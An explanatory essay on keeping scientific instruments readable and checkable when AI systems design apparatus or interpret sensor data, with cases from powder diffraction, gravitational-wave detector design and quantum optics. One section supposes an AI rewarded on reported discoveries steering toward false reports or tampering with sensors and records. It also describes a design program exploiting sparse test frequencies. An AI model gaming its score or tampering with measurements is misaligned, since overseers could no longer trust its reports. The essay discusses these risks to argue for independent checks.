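# Human-readable instruments when AI designs scientific measurement

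## From physical event to readable result

Scientific measurement turns a physical event into a result that people can use as evidence, through a series of steps called the measurement chain. An apparatus produces an effect, a sensor responds to it, a computer processes the sensor's output, and a person or program selects what to record. For most of the history of science, people designed the whole chain, and a trained person could usually trace a result back to the effect that produced it. Machine-learning systems now carry out many of the steps, and AI systems have begun to design some of them. If people can no longer read an instrument's output, or check it by means the AI system did not design, they lose a way to find out whether the system is wrong or misleading them.

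### A powder and its pattern

Powder X-ray diffraction, the usual way to identify the crystalline compounds in a powder, includes every step of the chain from physical event to readable result. An X-ray tube sends a beam of known wavelength λ at the powder. The atoms in each grain lie in parallel planes, and planes a distance d apart reflect the beam strongly only at the angle θ that satisfies Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ. A detector moves through the angles and counts X-rays. These counts are the raw data, the sensor's output before any step that interprets, reconstructs or selects it. A plot of the counts against 2θ, the angle by which the beam has turned, shows a row of peaks. Each crystal structure has its own set of plane spacings, so its row of peaks is unique or nearly so.

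Researchers once matched these peaks by hand. In 1938, Hanawalt introduced a method for looking up the major peaks in a table of known substances (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025, *Dara*). If three peaks matched, the substance was probably present. Computer programs later took over the search. A more demanding technique, Rietveld refinement, calculates the whole pattern that a proposed mixture should give. It then adjusts the proposal to minimize the residual, which is the difference between the measured and calculated patterns.

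Tong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable machine learning framework for multiphase identification from powder X-ray diffraction*, use neural networks to narrow the list of possible compounds before refinement. Their program, GALAXI, has one small network for each compound, 64,594 in the public version. Trained on simulated patterns, each network outputs a probability that its compound is in the sample. Compounds that score above 0.5 go on to the refinement program Dara, which picks the combination that fits best. On 61 test patterns, the whole procedure reached an F1 score of 0.935, where 1 would mean no compound missed and none wrongly added. When the team compared the networks alone with four earlier methods, GALAXI's top 15 candidates included every compound in the sample for 82.0% of the patterns, against 32.8% to 47.5% for the others.

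A person could still inspect the diffraction pattern, but a laboratory where robots make samples around the clock has little time for that. Fei and colleagues write that human analysis of patterns "has become impractical" as the number of samples grows, and *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes manual identification as a break in end-to-end automation. Some developers resist this trend, and *XMatcher* (2026) presents open software that leaves the final verification to an expert. In the case considered here, however, the program names the compound, the name goes into the record, and nobody looks at the pattern.

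Tong and colleagues tested how their networks fail. When they shifted the patterns of three compounds sideways, the probability for the right compound stayed above 0.999 up to a shift of 0.3 degrees, fell sharply at 0.5 and was near zero from 0.75 on. Molybdenum trioxide, whose crystals tend to settle in the same orientation, scored 0.052. After one minute in a ball mill, which made the orientations more random, it scored 0.998. For a pure sample of the lithium titanium oxide Li₂TiO₃, the full program also reported the similar compound LiTiO₂, because adding it improved the fit. A crystallographer looking at the pattern would have a fair chance of noticing displaced peaks or odd intensities, but the record shows only names and weight percentages.

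### Calibration and traceability

Calibration exists to remove errors such as a reading that is off by half a degree. The international vocabulary of metrology, as quoted by the laboratory accreditation body IAS (2022), defines calibration as an operation in two steps. The first step establishes how an instrument's indications relate to the known values of a standard, with the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn a new indication into a result.

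Operators can use silicon powder to check the angle scale of a powder diffractometer. *Standard Reference Material 640g* (2024), a certificate from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, accompanies about 7.5 grams of silicon powder with a certified lattice parameter, the edge length of the crystal's repeating unit. From that length, the spacing between the planes that produce silicon's strongest peak is 0.31356 nanometres. With the usual copper X-ray tube, Bragg's law gives sin θ = 0.15406 / (2 × 0.31356), which puts the peak at 2θ = 28.44 degrees. If the diffractometer shows it at 28.94, the angle scale is off by half a degree, and the operator can correct every later reading. This procedure doesn't correct for differences in height between samples. In a diffractometer of radius R, a sample that sits a distance z off its proper height shifts each peak by −2z cos θ / R radians,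 and the next sample may sit at a different height.

The silicon's lattice spacing must itself be traceable to a reference. Under the entry *metrological traceability* in the JCGM's vocabulary, this requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" from the result to the reference. Each calibration adds to the measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value plausibly lies. The chain for silicon starts at the definition of the metre. Interferometry ties the lattice spacing of one standard crystal to that definition, and NIST then compares other crystals with that one. *Certification of Standard Reference Material® 640g* (Cline, Mendenhall and colleagues, 2024) gives a spacing of 0.543102055 nanometres for the silicon before grinding, with an uncertainty of ±0.000000027. For the powder, the uncertainty is ±0.000008, about 300 times as wide, and a laboratory's own diffractometer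 adds more. These calibrations support the measured positions of the peaks, but they don't show whether the software has identified the peaks correctly.

### Three tests of readability

An instrument is human-readable if it passes three tests. A trained person must be able to read the output and say what it means (the reading test), trace it back to the physical effect that produced it (the tracing test), and confirm or refute it by means that the AI system did not design (the checking test).

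An instrument's result can be easy to read but hard to trace to its physical origin. GALAXI's list of compounds is far easier to read than a row of peaks, but it is hard to trace because each network has about 460,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody can point to the one that stands for a plane spacing. The list can still be checked as long as the laboratory keeps the pattern and some of the powder. The reverse case occurs in biology. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book on experiment, the philosopher Ian Hacking cites a textbook on images that record only where the radioactive atoms in a specimen lie. The physical origin of these images is clear, but people generally cannot interpret one until they lay it over an ordinary photograph of the same specimen.

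Anyone could look through an early microscope and describe what they saw, but nobody had a second way to check whether it was real. Xavier Bichat, a founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory in 1800. Microscopists saw globules that were produced by the instrument, and into the 1860s they seriously debated whether these were part of living matter.

The diffraction pattern passes the reading and tracing tests but can still mislead. As Fei and colleagues explain, it carries information about structure but none directly about composition, so different combinations of compounds may fit it equally well. Closer study of the same peaks will not show which combination is present, but an elemental analysis, for example by X-ray fluorescence, may.

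None of the tests requires a person to perceive the event with the naked eye. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, however, as Larraín (2024) summarises him, held that we may believe in what we perceive without instruments, while through a microscope we can claim only to see images. The chapter *Experience generalized* argues that the authority of experience comes from an unbroken physical connection between event and record, which human sense organs never secured by themselves. Like that chapter, the tracing test does not depend on the unaided eye, but it also requires that someone be able to follow the connection.

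### Fixed and learned instruments

Bragg's law is a fixed mapping from signal to quantity, which physicists specified in advance and can justify from a model of how X-rays scatter. A learned instrument gets its mapping from data through machine learning. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that the training data, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training, and the other modelling choices become part of the measurement procedure.

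GALAXI's developers limited the simulated peak shifts to 0.3 degrees because wider shifts make the peaks of different compounds overlap and produce false identifications. They also penalised a missed compound more heavily than a false one. As a result, the networks alone find 97.5% of the compounds that are present, but only 18% of the compounds they flag are really there, and the refinement has to discard the rest. Another team could have made other reasonable choices and built an instrument that gives a different answer for the same powder.

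Žliobaitė's more far-reaching claim is that learned instruments change where uncertainty enters. With a fixed instrument, it enters after the measurement and limits what one may conclude from it, as the ± figure for the silicon does. With a learned instrument, ignorance about the training data and the model's structure helps determine the measurement itself. The 0.052 for molybdenum trioxide mostly reflects which patterns the developers simulated, though it looks like a property of the powder. A single score like this also combines sources of doubt that a scientist would want to keep separate, such as noise, a poor model and a sample unlike anything in the training set.

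The usual safeguards are therefore weaker for learned instruments. Calibration may show how such an instrument behaves only on data similar to the test data. Replication requires comparable instruments, but two systems with the same specification may differ in training data or in a recent update. Žliobaitė argues that techniques for highlighting which input features influenced an output are of limited help, since they seldom show whether the measurement is valid for its purpose.

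Learned steps can still improve an instrument's accuracy. When Tong and colleagues gave the refinement program all 365 candidate compounds without the networks' preselection, its F1 score dropped from 0.935 to 0.817. Fixed steps also make mistakes, as when the refinement kept the spurious LiTiO₂. But a student can understand that this happened because an extra component gives the calculation more freedom to fit the data. To find out where the networks fail, the developers had to vary the input and watch the probability fall.

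### Epistemic opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the output. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. A review of his earlier book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists two sources of opacity: a computation may run too fast for people to follow, or no explicit algorithm may link input to output.

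Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant. Large units, such as the state of a simulated system at one moment, are few enough for a scientist to know, but if the elements are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

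This version is more useful for instruments because it allows comparison. Hanawalt's table is hardly opaque. Rietveld refinement involves more arithmetic than anyone would check by hand, but a crystallographer can say why a given peak appears where it does. The networks in GALAXI are more opaque than either, although every number in them can be inspected. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, makes the same observation about deep learning in general, where the mathematics is fully visible but nobody can interpret a model's overall logic in terms of what it models.

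### Why scientists trusted instruments they could not see through

Readers may ask why readability matters, since scientists have long relied on instruments that were opaque to them, such as electron microscopes and electronic particle detectors. Hacking notes that hardly any biologist knows enough optics to satisfy a physicist, and that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. He also describes how people first explained the field emission microscope's pictures of large molecules as shadows, and kept trusting the pictures after learning that they came from diffraction. Duede recalls that Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction, and holds that opacity does not matter for knowledge wherever people can verify the output independently.

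Many physicists take a similar view. In *AI's black box problem*, a 2026 report for *Physics World*, Malone quotes the theorist David Sutherland, who ranks reproducibility above interpretability. She notes that without machine learning, the measurements of the Higgs boson would have needed 15% to 125% more data to reach the same sensitivity. The philosopher Durán argues more generally that a good record of reliability can justify trust in an opaque algorithm. He has to answer a critic who points out that serious errors can be too rare to affect the statistics.

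These arguments show that the tracing test alone is not enough to decide whether an instrument deserves trust. They also depend on the reasons people had for trusting older instruments. There were three main reasons, and they are affected differently when AI designs the chain.

**Known physics.** In a Geiger counter, a charged particle frees an electron in a gas under high voltage, that electron frees others, and under the right conditions the resulting avalanche must produce a measurable pulse. Duede argues that this kind of physical necessity justifies trusting an instrument even when nobody has a theory of how it works, as with early telescopes and litmus. On his account, once careful tests have established the limits within which such a device works, physical necessity ensures that it keeps working within them. A computer simulation has no such physical link to its subject, but it rests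 on equations and numerical methods that people understand. Duede concludes that deep learning has neither kind of support. He still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on it, but that philosophers have yet to explain exactly how. In the powder case, known physics covers the beam, the crystal and the detector, but not the networks. If an AI system also designed the apparatus, known physics may cover less of the process.

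**Calibration.** Hacking describes tiny metal grids that microscopists use to find their place on a specimen. Someone draws a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, and shrinks it photographically. Every kind of microscope then shows the same letters, and people know the letters are right because they put them there. The silicon powder calibrates a diffractometer in a similar way, and one correction of the angle scale holds for every compound because Bragg's law does. With learned instruments, there is no guarantee that a check on one compound holds for another. When Tong and colleagues placed samples 1.0 millimetre off their proper position, the probability for one iron oxide, Fe₃O₄, was still 0.917, but the probability for another, Fe₂O₃, fell to 0.009. A test with only the first oxide would not have revealed the problem with the second.

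**Agreement between different methods.** Hacking's first laboratory experience was with small dots that an electron microscope showed in blood platelets. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the instrument had created them. Skaer photographed the same squares of the same grid through a fluorescence microscope, which uses an unrelated physical process, and found the dots in the same places. He changed his mind after five minutes with the pictures. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two processes with virtually nothing in common repeatedly produced identical false patterns. Hacking also relies on other evidence, since microscopists inject fluid into a cell and watch what happens, and biochemistry confirms much of what they see.

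Agreement is the least affected of the three, because it does not depend on understanding the instrument. It needs an independent channel, meaning a second route from the same event to a result that does not share the first route's causes of error. GALAXI's networks and its refinement step share one such cause, because both draw on the same database of crystal structures and will miss any compound it lacks. An elemental analysis of the powder comes much closer to Skaer's second microscope.

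### Honest error and readings that serve the system

Hacking adds that people made all these instruments, and that doubting the grid would require imagining a malign demon at work in the microscope. An instrument maker in 1983 could safely dismiss that possibility, but dismissing it is less safe when one AI system chooses the experiment, processes the signal and does better, by its own measure of success, if the reading comes out a certain way.

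Most trouble with learned instruments is honest error, meaning a wrong reading that benefits no part of the measurement chain. Žliobaitė writes only about risks of this kind. Other researchers disputed the 41 new materials reported by the A-Lab, an automated laboratory, but as far as anyone has shown, the trouble there was also honest error. Honest errors do not change when people look for them. A network that fails at a shift of half a degree will keep failing at that shift, so a few test samples can reveal the weakness to an overseer, the person or group responsible for checking what an AI system does and reports.

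Readings can become less reliable when an AI system is rewarded for them. Suppose a program plans a laboratory's experiments and is scored on the number of new compounds that the identification software reports. A false report raises the score as much as a real discovery, so a planner that learns from its score will tend to make more of the samples that cause false reports, even if it has no intention to deceive anyone. A more capable system might also interfere with the sensor, the processing or the record to show a success it has not achieved. AI safety researchers call this measurement tampering.

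A repeated scan, or a second network from the same system, may well expose an unintentional error, but neither offers much protection if the system has shaped both readings. The checking test therefore excludes any means of checking that the AI system designed. Certified silicon passes the test, as does a printed table of peaks if the person using it still knows how.

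## How AI designs measuring apparatus

In the powder laboratory, people designed the X-ray tube, the sample holder and the detector, and only the software was learned. Programs now design apparatus as well. *Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they have begun to move from tuning a few parameters to proposing entirely new layouts. The Nature comment article *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026) argues that new instruments have often led to breakthroughs, and that helping to design them might be AI's most important contribution to science.

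The idea dates from the 1990s, when engineers began to evolve hardware. A program varied a population of designs at random, tested them and bred from the best. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using at most 100 logic cells. Some cells had no wired connection to the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. It also performed worse on another part of the same chip and outside a narrow range of temperatures. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator and instead got a radio receiver that picked up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. Other evolved hardware was more dependable. In 2006 NASA flew an evolved antenna that looked like a bent paper clip, and engineers could measure its radiation pattern in a test chamber as they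 would any other antenna's.

### Urania, step by step

The best-documented recent case is Urania, a program that designs gravitational-wave detectors. A gravitational wave is a ripple in space-time caused by an event such as the merger of two black holes. At LIGO, the US observatory that first detected one in 2015, a beam splitter sends laser light down two perpendicular four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters how the returning beams interfere. Other mirrors send light back through the instrument to strengthen the signal.

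In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better layouts for gravitational wave detectors. They estimate that ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, not counting the choice of reflectivities and distances. On its page *Generative Optical Design*, Adhikari's group, Caltech Experimental Gravity, estimates that a larger template has roughly 10³⁰ possible configurations. By the group's count, people have explored about ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

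There are too many possible layouts for a program to try one at a time, so the physicists turned the choice of layout into a choice of numbers. Their template is a square grid of cells. Each cell has four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a Faraday isolator, which transmits light travelling one way and reflects light travelling the other way. Light enters on three sides of the grid and exits to a detector on the fourth. Raising a mirror's transmission until nearly all light passes through effectively removes it from the layout. With the right settings, the grid becomes LIGO Voyager, a next-generation design by human experts.

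The free parameters include the power of each laser, the transmission and mass of each mirror, and the distances between the parts. A 3 × 3 grid of cells has up to 187 parameters, and a 5 × 5 grid has up to 463. Some inputs are squeezed light. Physicists make it by reducing the quantum noise in one property of the light, which increases the noise in another.

**The objective.** A physics simulator called Finesse calculates the noise at the detector divided by the detector's response to a gravitational wave. This ratio, S(f), depends on the frequency f, and a smaller value means a more sensitive instrument. Urania in effect minimizes

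∫ log S(f) df + α × (penalty for power in the optics) + β × (penalty for power on the detector)

over a chosen band, which it samples at 100 frequencies. Because of the logarithm, halving the noise is worth the same at every frequency.

The penalties rule out light strong enough to distort the optics or damage the detector. Hard limits on the parameters keep the designs close to what Voyager's engineers consider feasible. No light path may exceed four kilometres, the suspended mirrors must weigh between 10 grams and 200 kilograms, and every element loses at least five millionths of the light.

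Urania, which contains no neural networks, starts its search from a pool of thousands of grids, many with random settings. A thousand searches run in parallel. Each takes a grid from the pool, favoring better ones, changes it slightly, and then follows the gradient, the direction in which the score improves fastest. If the new grid scores better than the original, it takes the original's place in the pool. The score tends to stay flat for long stretches and then jump when a search finds a new strategy. The whole project used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor.

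A separate pruning routine removes unnecessary parts. It sets the transmission of one optical element to its maximum or minimum, runs the simulation again and keeps the new setting if the sensitivity hardly changes. It tests the spaces between elements in the same way. This usually removes most of the lasers and sources of squeezed light.

For a fair comparison, the physicists first used a program to optimize more than 50 parameters of Voyager for each band, so a design that still beats Voyager must have a better layout as well as better settings. Krenn and colleagues report 50 such designs and have published them as a "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo", though their counts for each target add up to 59.

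| Target | Band | Designs | Largest gain in sensitivity over optimized Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose (broadband) | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times |

A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect sources twice as far away, and so covers eight times the volume of space. Averaged over its band, the best design for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive as optimized Voyager, which gives a 68.7-fold gain in observable volume. The best supernova design gives a 3.8-fold gain. Caltech Experimental Gravity puts the gain for neutron-star mergers at about 50-fold.

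All of these designs are simulated, and their gains depend on which kinds of noise the simulation includes. Krenn and colleagues include quantum noise and the laser's own fluctuations in the main comparison, and mostly treat thermal noise separately. On the group's page, the score includes thermal noise but not yet laser noise, and the group warns that adding the missing sources may change which layouts are best. The designs would also be hard to manufacture because some reflectivities would have to be accurate to about 0.1%, although operators could compensate for many other errors by adjusting the lasers.

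### The three-kilometre ring

Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how the physicists came to understand one of the designs. Adhikari recalled that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people" and had no sense of symmetry. After the team cleaned them up, one still contained an extra three-kilometre-long ring between the main interferometer and the detector. Adhikari would have called it ridiculous if a student had proposed it. After months of work, the team concluded that the ring was probably applying theoretical principles for reducing quantum noise, which Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

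The paper's broadband design evidently contains the same part, described as a three-kilometre filter cavity. Light pushes on the mirrors in the arms, and brighter light pushes harder, so random changes in brightness move the mirrors. This movement shifts the phase of the light, as a gravitational wave also does. Because the brightness changes and the phase shifts they cause are linked, a suitable filter can make them partly cancel before the light reaches the detector. To check this reading of the design, the physicists simulated a weak extra beam and found that fluctuations in its brightness hardly reached the output. They also found that, unlike in the older theory, an isolator returns a little of the filtered light to the interferometer, which improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

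Caltech Experimental Gravity explains the broadband gain differently. According to its page, cavities inside the interferometer offset a frequency-dependent delay that would otherwise narrow the detector's bandwidth. If both accounts describe the same layout, at least one is incomplete, but the simulated sensitivity is the same whichever is right.

Adhikari estimates that LIGO's sensitivity would have been 10% to 15% better all along if such ideas had been available when it was being built, a modest gain compared with the figures in the table.

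### Designs that people have built

Other computer-designed apparatus has already been built. In early 2016 the physicist Mario Krenn was studying the output of MELVIN, a program that combined the standard parts of quantum-optics experiments in new ways. One solution made no sense, and Krenn first thought the program had a bug, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprises from AI research, cites experiments from this line of work that experts first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

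A later program, PyTheus, provided a clearer test. It represents all possible experiments of a given size as one large graph, then adjusts the graph's numbers until the calculated output matches the desired state. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state even at a distance. In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed doing this by starting with two entangled pairs and measuring one photon from each. PyTheus's design looked nothing like theirs. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. The design was simpler and relied on an effect from another area of optics. The team confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that it should work, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and found that it did.

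Engineers have built AI-designed wireless chips without an explanation of why the designs work. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton starts from the performance a chip should have and works backwards to a layout. The results often defy intuition, according to Princeton University (2025). A neural network predicts how a given pattern of metal will transmit and radiate signals, and a second program varies the pattern until the prediction meets the requirements. The group had several of the chips made, and they worked. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

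Search programs can produce strange designs without neural networks. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes chips that a guided random search designed without training data. They use several layers of metal, while the Princeton designs used one. Urania's grids are also hard to understand, although all their parts follow textbook optics. In each case, a program searched for performance, and its score did not reward layouts that people could follow.

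### Opaque design, readable output

People can read and calibrate an apparatus's output even if they don't understand its design. An engineer who can't explain how one of Sengupta's chips works can still feed it a signal of known frequency and strength and measure the output. The physicists could have run a detector with the three-kilometre ring before they knew what the ring was for. Its output would have been a light signal of the kind LIGO's operators already read, and they could have calibrated it by moving a mirror a known distance.

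Such a calibration would hold for Urania's detectors because the template allows only optics that are linear and don't change over time. In such a system, doubling the input doubles the output, and signals at different frequencies don't mix. Once operators have measured the response at one frequency, they know it for every weak signal at that frequency, whatever its source. There was no such guarantee for the networks that identified powders.

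But calibration shows only that a known cause produces the expected reading, so something else could produce the same reading undetected. Anyone who had tested Bird and Layzell's circuit on its original bench would have seen a good oscillation and been wrong about its source. Of the three tests of readability, an apparatus with an opaque design can pass the reading and checking tests, but it passes the tracing test only in part.

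The separation between design and output also weakens when one program designs the apparatus and the processing together. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes simulations in which a gradient runs from the final scientific result back through the reconstruction of events to the hardware. In *Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Full Simulations*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents adjust a particle detector's geometry, electronics and reconstruction software settings in one procedure. The agents reached the best region with fewer trials than a complete search would need. Such a procedure doesn't require the sensor's signals to make sense without the software. If they don't, people lose the ability to understand the output as well as the design.

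### Making designs legible

Urania's pruning is the simplest way to make a design easier to follow. For three of the designs, the physicists continued pruning by hand. For example, where a small group of mirrors only shifted the phase of the light, they replaced the group with a single mirror. They also tested their explanations by switching off one physical effect at a time. In the supernova design, they made the simulated mirrors infinitely heavy so that light could no longer push them. Most of the signal disappeared, because the push had been amplifying it about a thousandfold.

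Making a design easier to understand can reduce its performance. Krenn and colleagues gave up a factor of two in sensitivity to get a version of the neutron-star design that they could explain. The headline gain in observable volume, about 69-fold, is for the design that people understand less well. If the factor of two holds across the band, the gain for the version they could explain is about 9-fold.

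Other developers restrict the program from the start. *AI-driven robotics for optics* presents language models that turn a plain description into an optical setup that a robot can build. The models draw on a fixed set of components, and the stated aim is reliable, useful setups rather than unlimited discovery. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to the geometry and materials of particle detectors. The agent tries each idea in a fast approximate model before running a full simulation, and it records where every result came from. This record lets a person reconstruct how the agent arrived at a proposal, though it may not explain why the proposal works.

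Meta-design, introduced in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (Arlt, Duan and colleagues, 2024), goes furthest towards an explanation. A language model writes a short Python program that generates the right setup for every member of a family of experiments. The paper compares this to a program that draws a polygon by repeating "draw a line, turn by 360/N degrees" N times. The polygon program shows the general rule, which someone looking at a drawing of a heptagon would have to work out.

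The experiments produce entangled states of many photons. In the best-known family, the GHZ states, all the photons are in mode 0 and all are in mode 1 at once, and there is a state for four photons, six, eight and so on. Calculating which state a setup produces is much easier than finding a setup that produces a given state. The researchers therefore generated random programs, calculated the first three states each would produce, and trained a language model on 56 million of these pairs to predict the program from the states. The model has 133 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

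They then gave it the first three members of 20 families of quantum states that physicists care about. For six families, it wrote a program that also gave the right setups for the larger members they checked. Researchers already knew a rule for four of these families, and the other two rules were new. One of the new rules produces states in which no two neighbouring particles are both "spin up". This pattern was known from experiments with atoms, but nobody had known how to build it with photons. The setups contain repeated building blocks that correspond to the loop in the code, so a physicist can see how the pattern grows. When Gragera Garcés (2026) reported on the work in *Meta-design*, for *Physics World*, the team had checked these setups by simulation, but no laboratory had yet built them.

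Meta-design makes the experiment legible, though the language model that wrote the program remains as opaque as any other. This opacity matters less, because a physicist can check the program without knowing where it came from.

### Must people understand it, or only test it?

"The task of humans is to understand what the machine has done," Krenn said in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. Wengenmayr, in *Artificial Inspiration*, gives a reason specific to physics, where the goal is to understand a system and a black box prevents that. The physicist Kyle Cranmer made a similar complaint to Quanta Magazine about a dark matter formula that a program had found. The formula fits the data very well, but "it's lacking the story about how you get there".

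On the other side, Sengupta accepts better-performing chips that nobody can explain. Sutherland and Durán argue for this position more generally. Sutherland ranks reproducibility above interpretability, and Durán would trust an opaque method with a good enough record. Dharna and colleagues call for both rigorous verification and human scientific judgment.

The disagreement comes partly from the different jobs the devices do. A wireless chip has a specification, and if it fails, users lose their connection and complain. A detector for supernova waves looks for a signal that nobody has recorded, so its output can't be compared with a known answer, and a fault could be mistaken for a discovery. The behavior of such an instrument under untested conditions therefore matters most, and several of these projects ran into faults under such conditions.

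When Krenn and colleagues scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, the design program Urania produced detectors with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. Such a detector performs excellently in the test but is nearly useless at the frequencies in between. A tester can expose this fault without knowing how the detector works, provided that the test frequencies are chosen independently of the program.

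Thermal noise was harder to catch because the main score left it out, so more runs with that score would not have revealed a problem. The physicists saw that this test was missing because they understood the parts. They knew that heat makes mirror coatings jitter and that the effect is worse where the beam is narrow, as it is in short cavities. When they calculated the noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with short cavities, so they raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized again. A prototype would have shown the same fault, but at much greater cost.

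A simulator is also a good test only within the range where it is accurate. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) replace much of the slow physics simulation with neural networks that imitate it. This makes the search faster, but an unusual layout may lie outside the networks' training data, and the networks could then miss a flaw in the design. The finished design should therefore be checked in the physics simulator before anyone relies on it.

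The meta-design results show that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Twelve of the 20 families yielded a program that matched all three given examples, but six of those programs failed on later members of their families. Arlt and colleagues point out that any finite list of examples fits more than one rule, so more examples would reduce the ambiguity without removing it. In their data, every program that was correct for the fourth member was also correct for the larger members they tested. One further test was therefore enough to identify the correct programs, but they could not have known this in advance. If a program is readable, a physicist can try to prove from the code that its rule holds for every size.

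Relying on human understanding can also lead to mistakes. Krenn would have discarded the design that Ma's group later built if he had trusted expert judgment alone. An explanation devised after the fact may satisfy people without being right. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* refers to this danger in its title, and the two accounts of the broadband detector suggest that it is real.

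The stronger position is that tests are indispensable and that understanding determines how far their results apply beyond the conditions tested. Without an explanation of how an apparatus works, people have reason to trust it only under conditions like those they have tried. For Thompson's circuit, that meant one corner of one chip at about one temperature. An explanation that has itself passed tests, such as the linear optics behind Urania's detectors, lets people rely on readings at signal strengths they never tried and predict which changes to the apparatus would require recalibration.

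## Sensors whose raw output only a model can interpret

A camera has a lens because people want to look at the picture. The lens sends light from each point of a scene to its own point on the sensor, so the raw data resemble the scene. If only a program will use the data, they don't need to resemble the scene, and designers can shape the sensor to suit the program. A sensor trained together with its software may produce numbers that no one can interpret without that software, whereas LIGO's operators could still have read the output of Urania's detectors.

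### Training the sensor with its software

Write the scene as a list of brightness values, x. The sensor turns it into readings

y = Ax + noise,

where the matrix A states how much light each reading collects from each point of the scene. In an ordinary camera, each reading collects light from roughly one point. A network f then turns y into a result, such as "two people in the room". In joint training, which engineers call deep optics when the sensor is a camera, a program simulates this whole chain and compares f(y) with the correct answer. It calculates how a small change to any number in A or f would affect the error, and adjusts both together. A manufacturer then builds optics that behave like the trained A.

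Nothing in this procedure keeps y readable, because the error depends on y only through f(y). If one A produces a clear picture, another could produce the same pixels shuffled by a fixed rule, and f could begin by undoing the shuffle. The results and the error would be the same, so training does not favor the clear picture. Even 16 pixels can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways, and nearly all of them look like noise. Training can also produce an A that blends light from many points into each reading, or drops information the task does not need.

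Some engineers treat this indifference as a design principle. Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Information-driven design of imaging systems* that "what matters is not how measurements appear visually" but how much information they contain. They score a sensor by its mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the total variability of the readings minus the part that comes from noise alone. Shuffling the pixels doesn't change this score. A sensor that has to tell one point of light from two, when both are equally likely, can score at most 1 bit. At 1 bit the best possible program is always right, and at 0 it can only guess.

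How far training moves a sensor's output away from a recognizable picture depends on the task. *VLM-Aware Meta-Optic Front-End Design for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (Kang et al., 2026) keeps the vision-language model fixed and trains only the optics. That model presumably learned from ordinary photographs, so something like a photograph probably suits it best. *Beyond Bayer* (2026) reports that optimizing the blur of the optics does not help when a program must label every pixel of a street scene, and proposes optimizing the colour filters instead. The case for giving up the picture is strongest when the question is simple and the sensor can deliver only a few readings.

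People write the error function, so they could add a term that rewards pictures people can read. *Privacy-Enhancing Optical Embeddings for Lensless Classification* (2022) describes a term with the opposite aim, which penalizes a design if an adversary's network performs well on its output. A readability term would be just as easy to add, though it would probably reduce accuracy somewhat or require more pixels.

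### Cameras and chips that withhold the picture

Lensless and coded cameras use a mask or diffuser to spread the light from each point over many pixels. *Key-Nets* (2020) proposed an early design in which the optics held a private key and only a matching network could use the output. Lian, Mandal and colleagues explain in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026) that when the optics are fixed, anyone who knows or can estimate how they transform the light can recover whatever information the measurement contains, and whatever the optics remove is lost to everyone.

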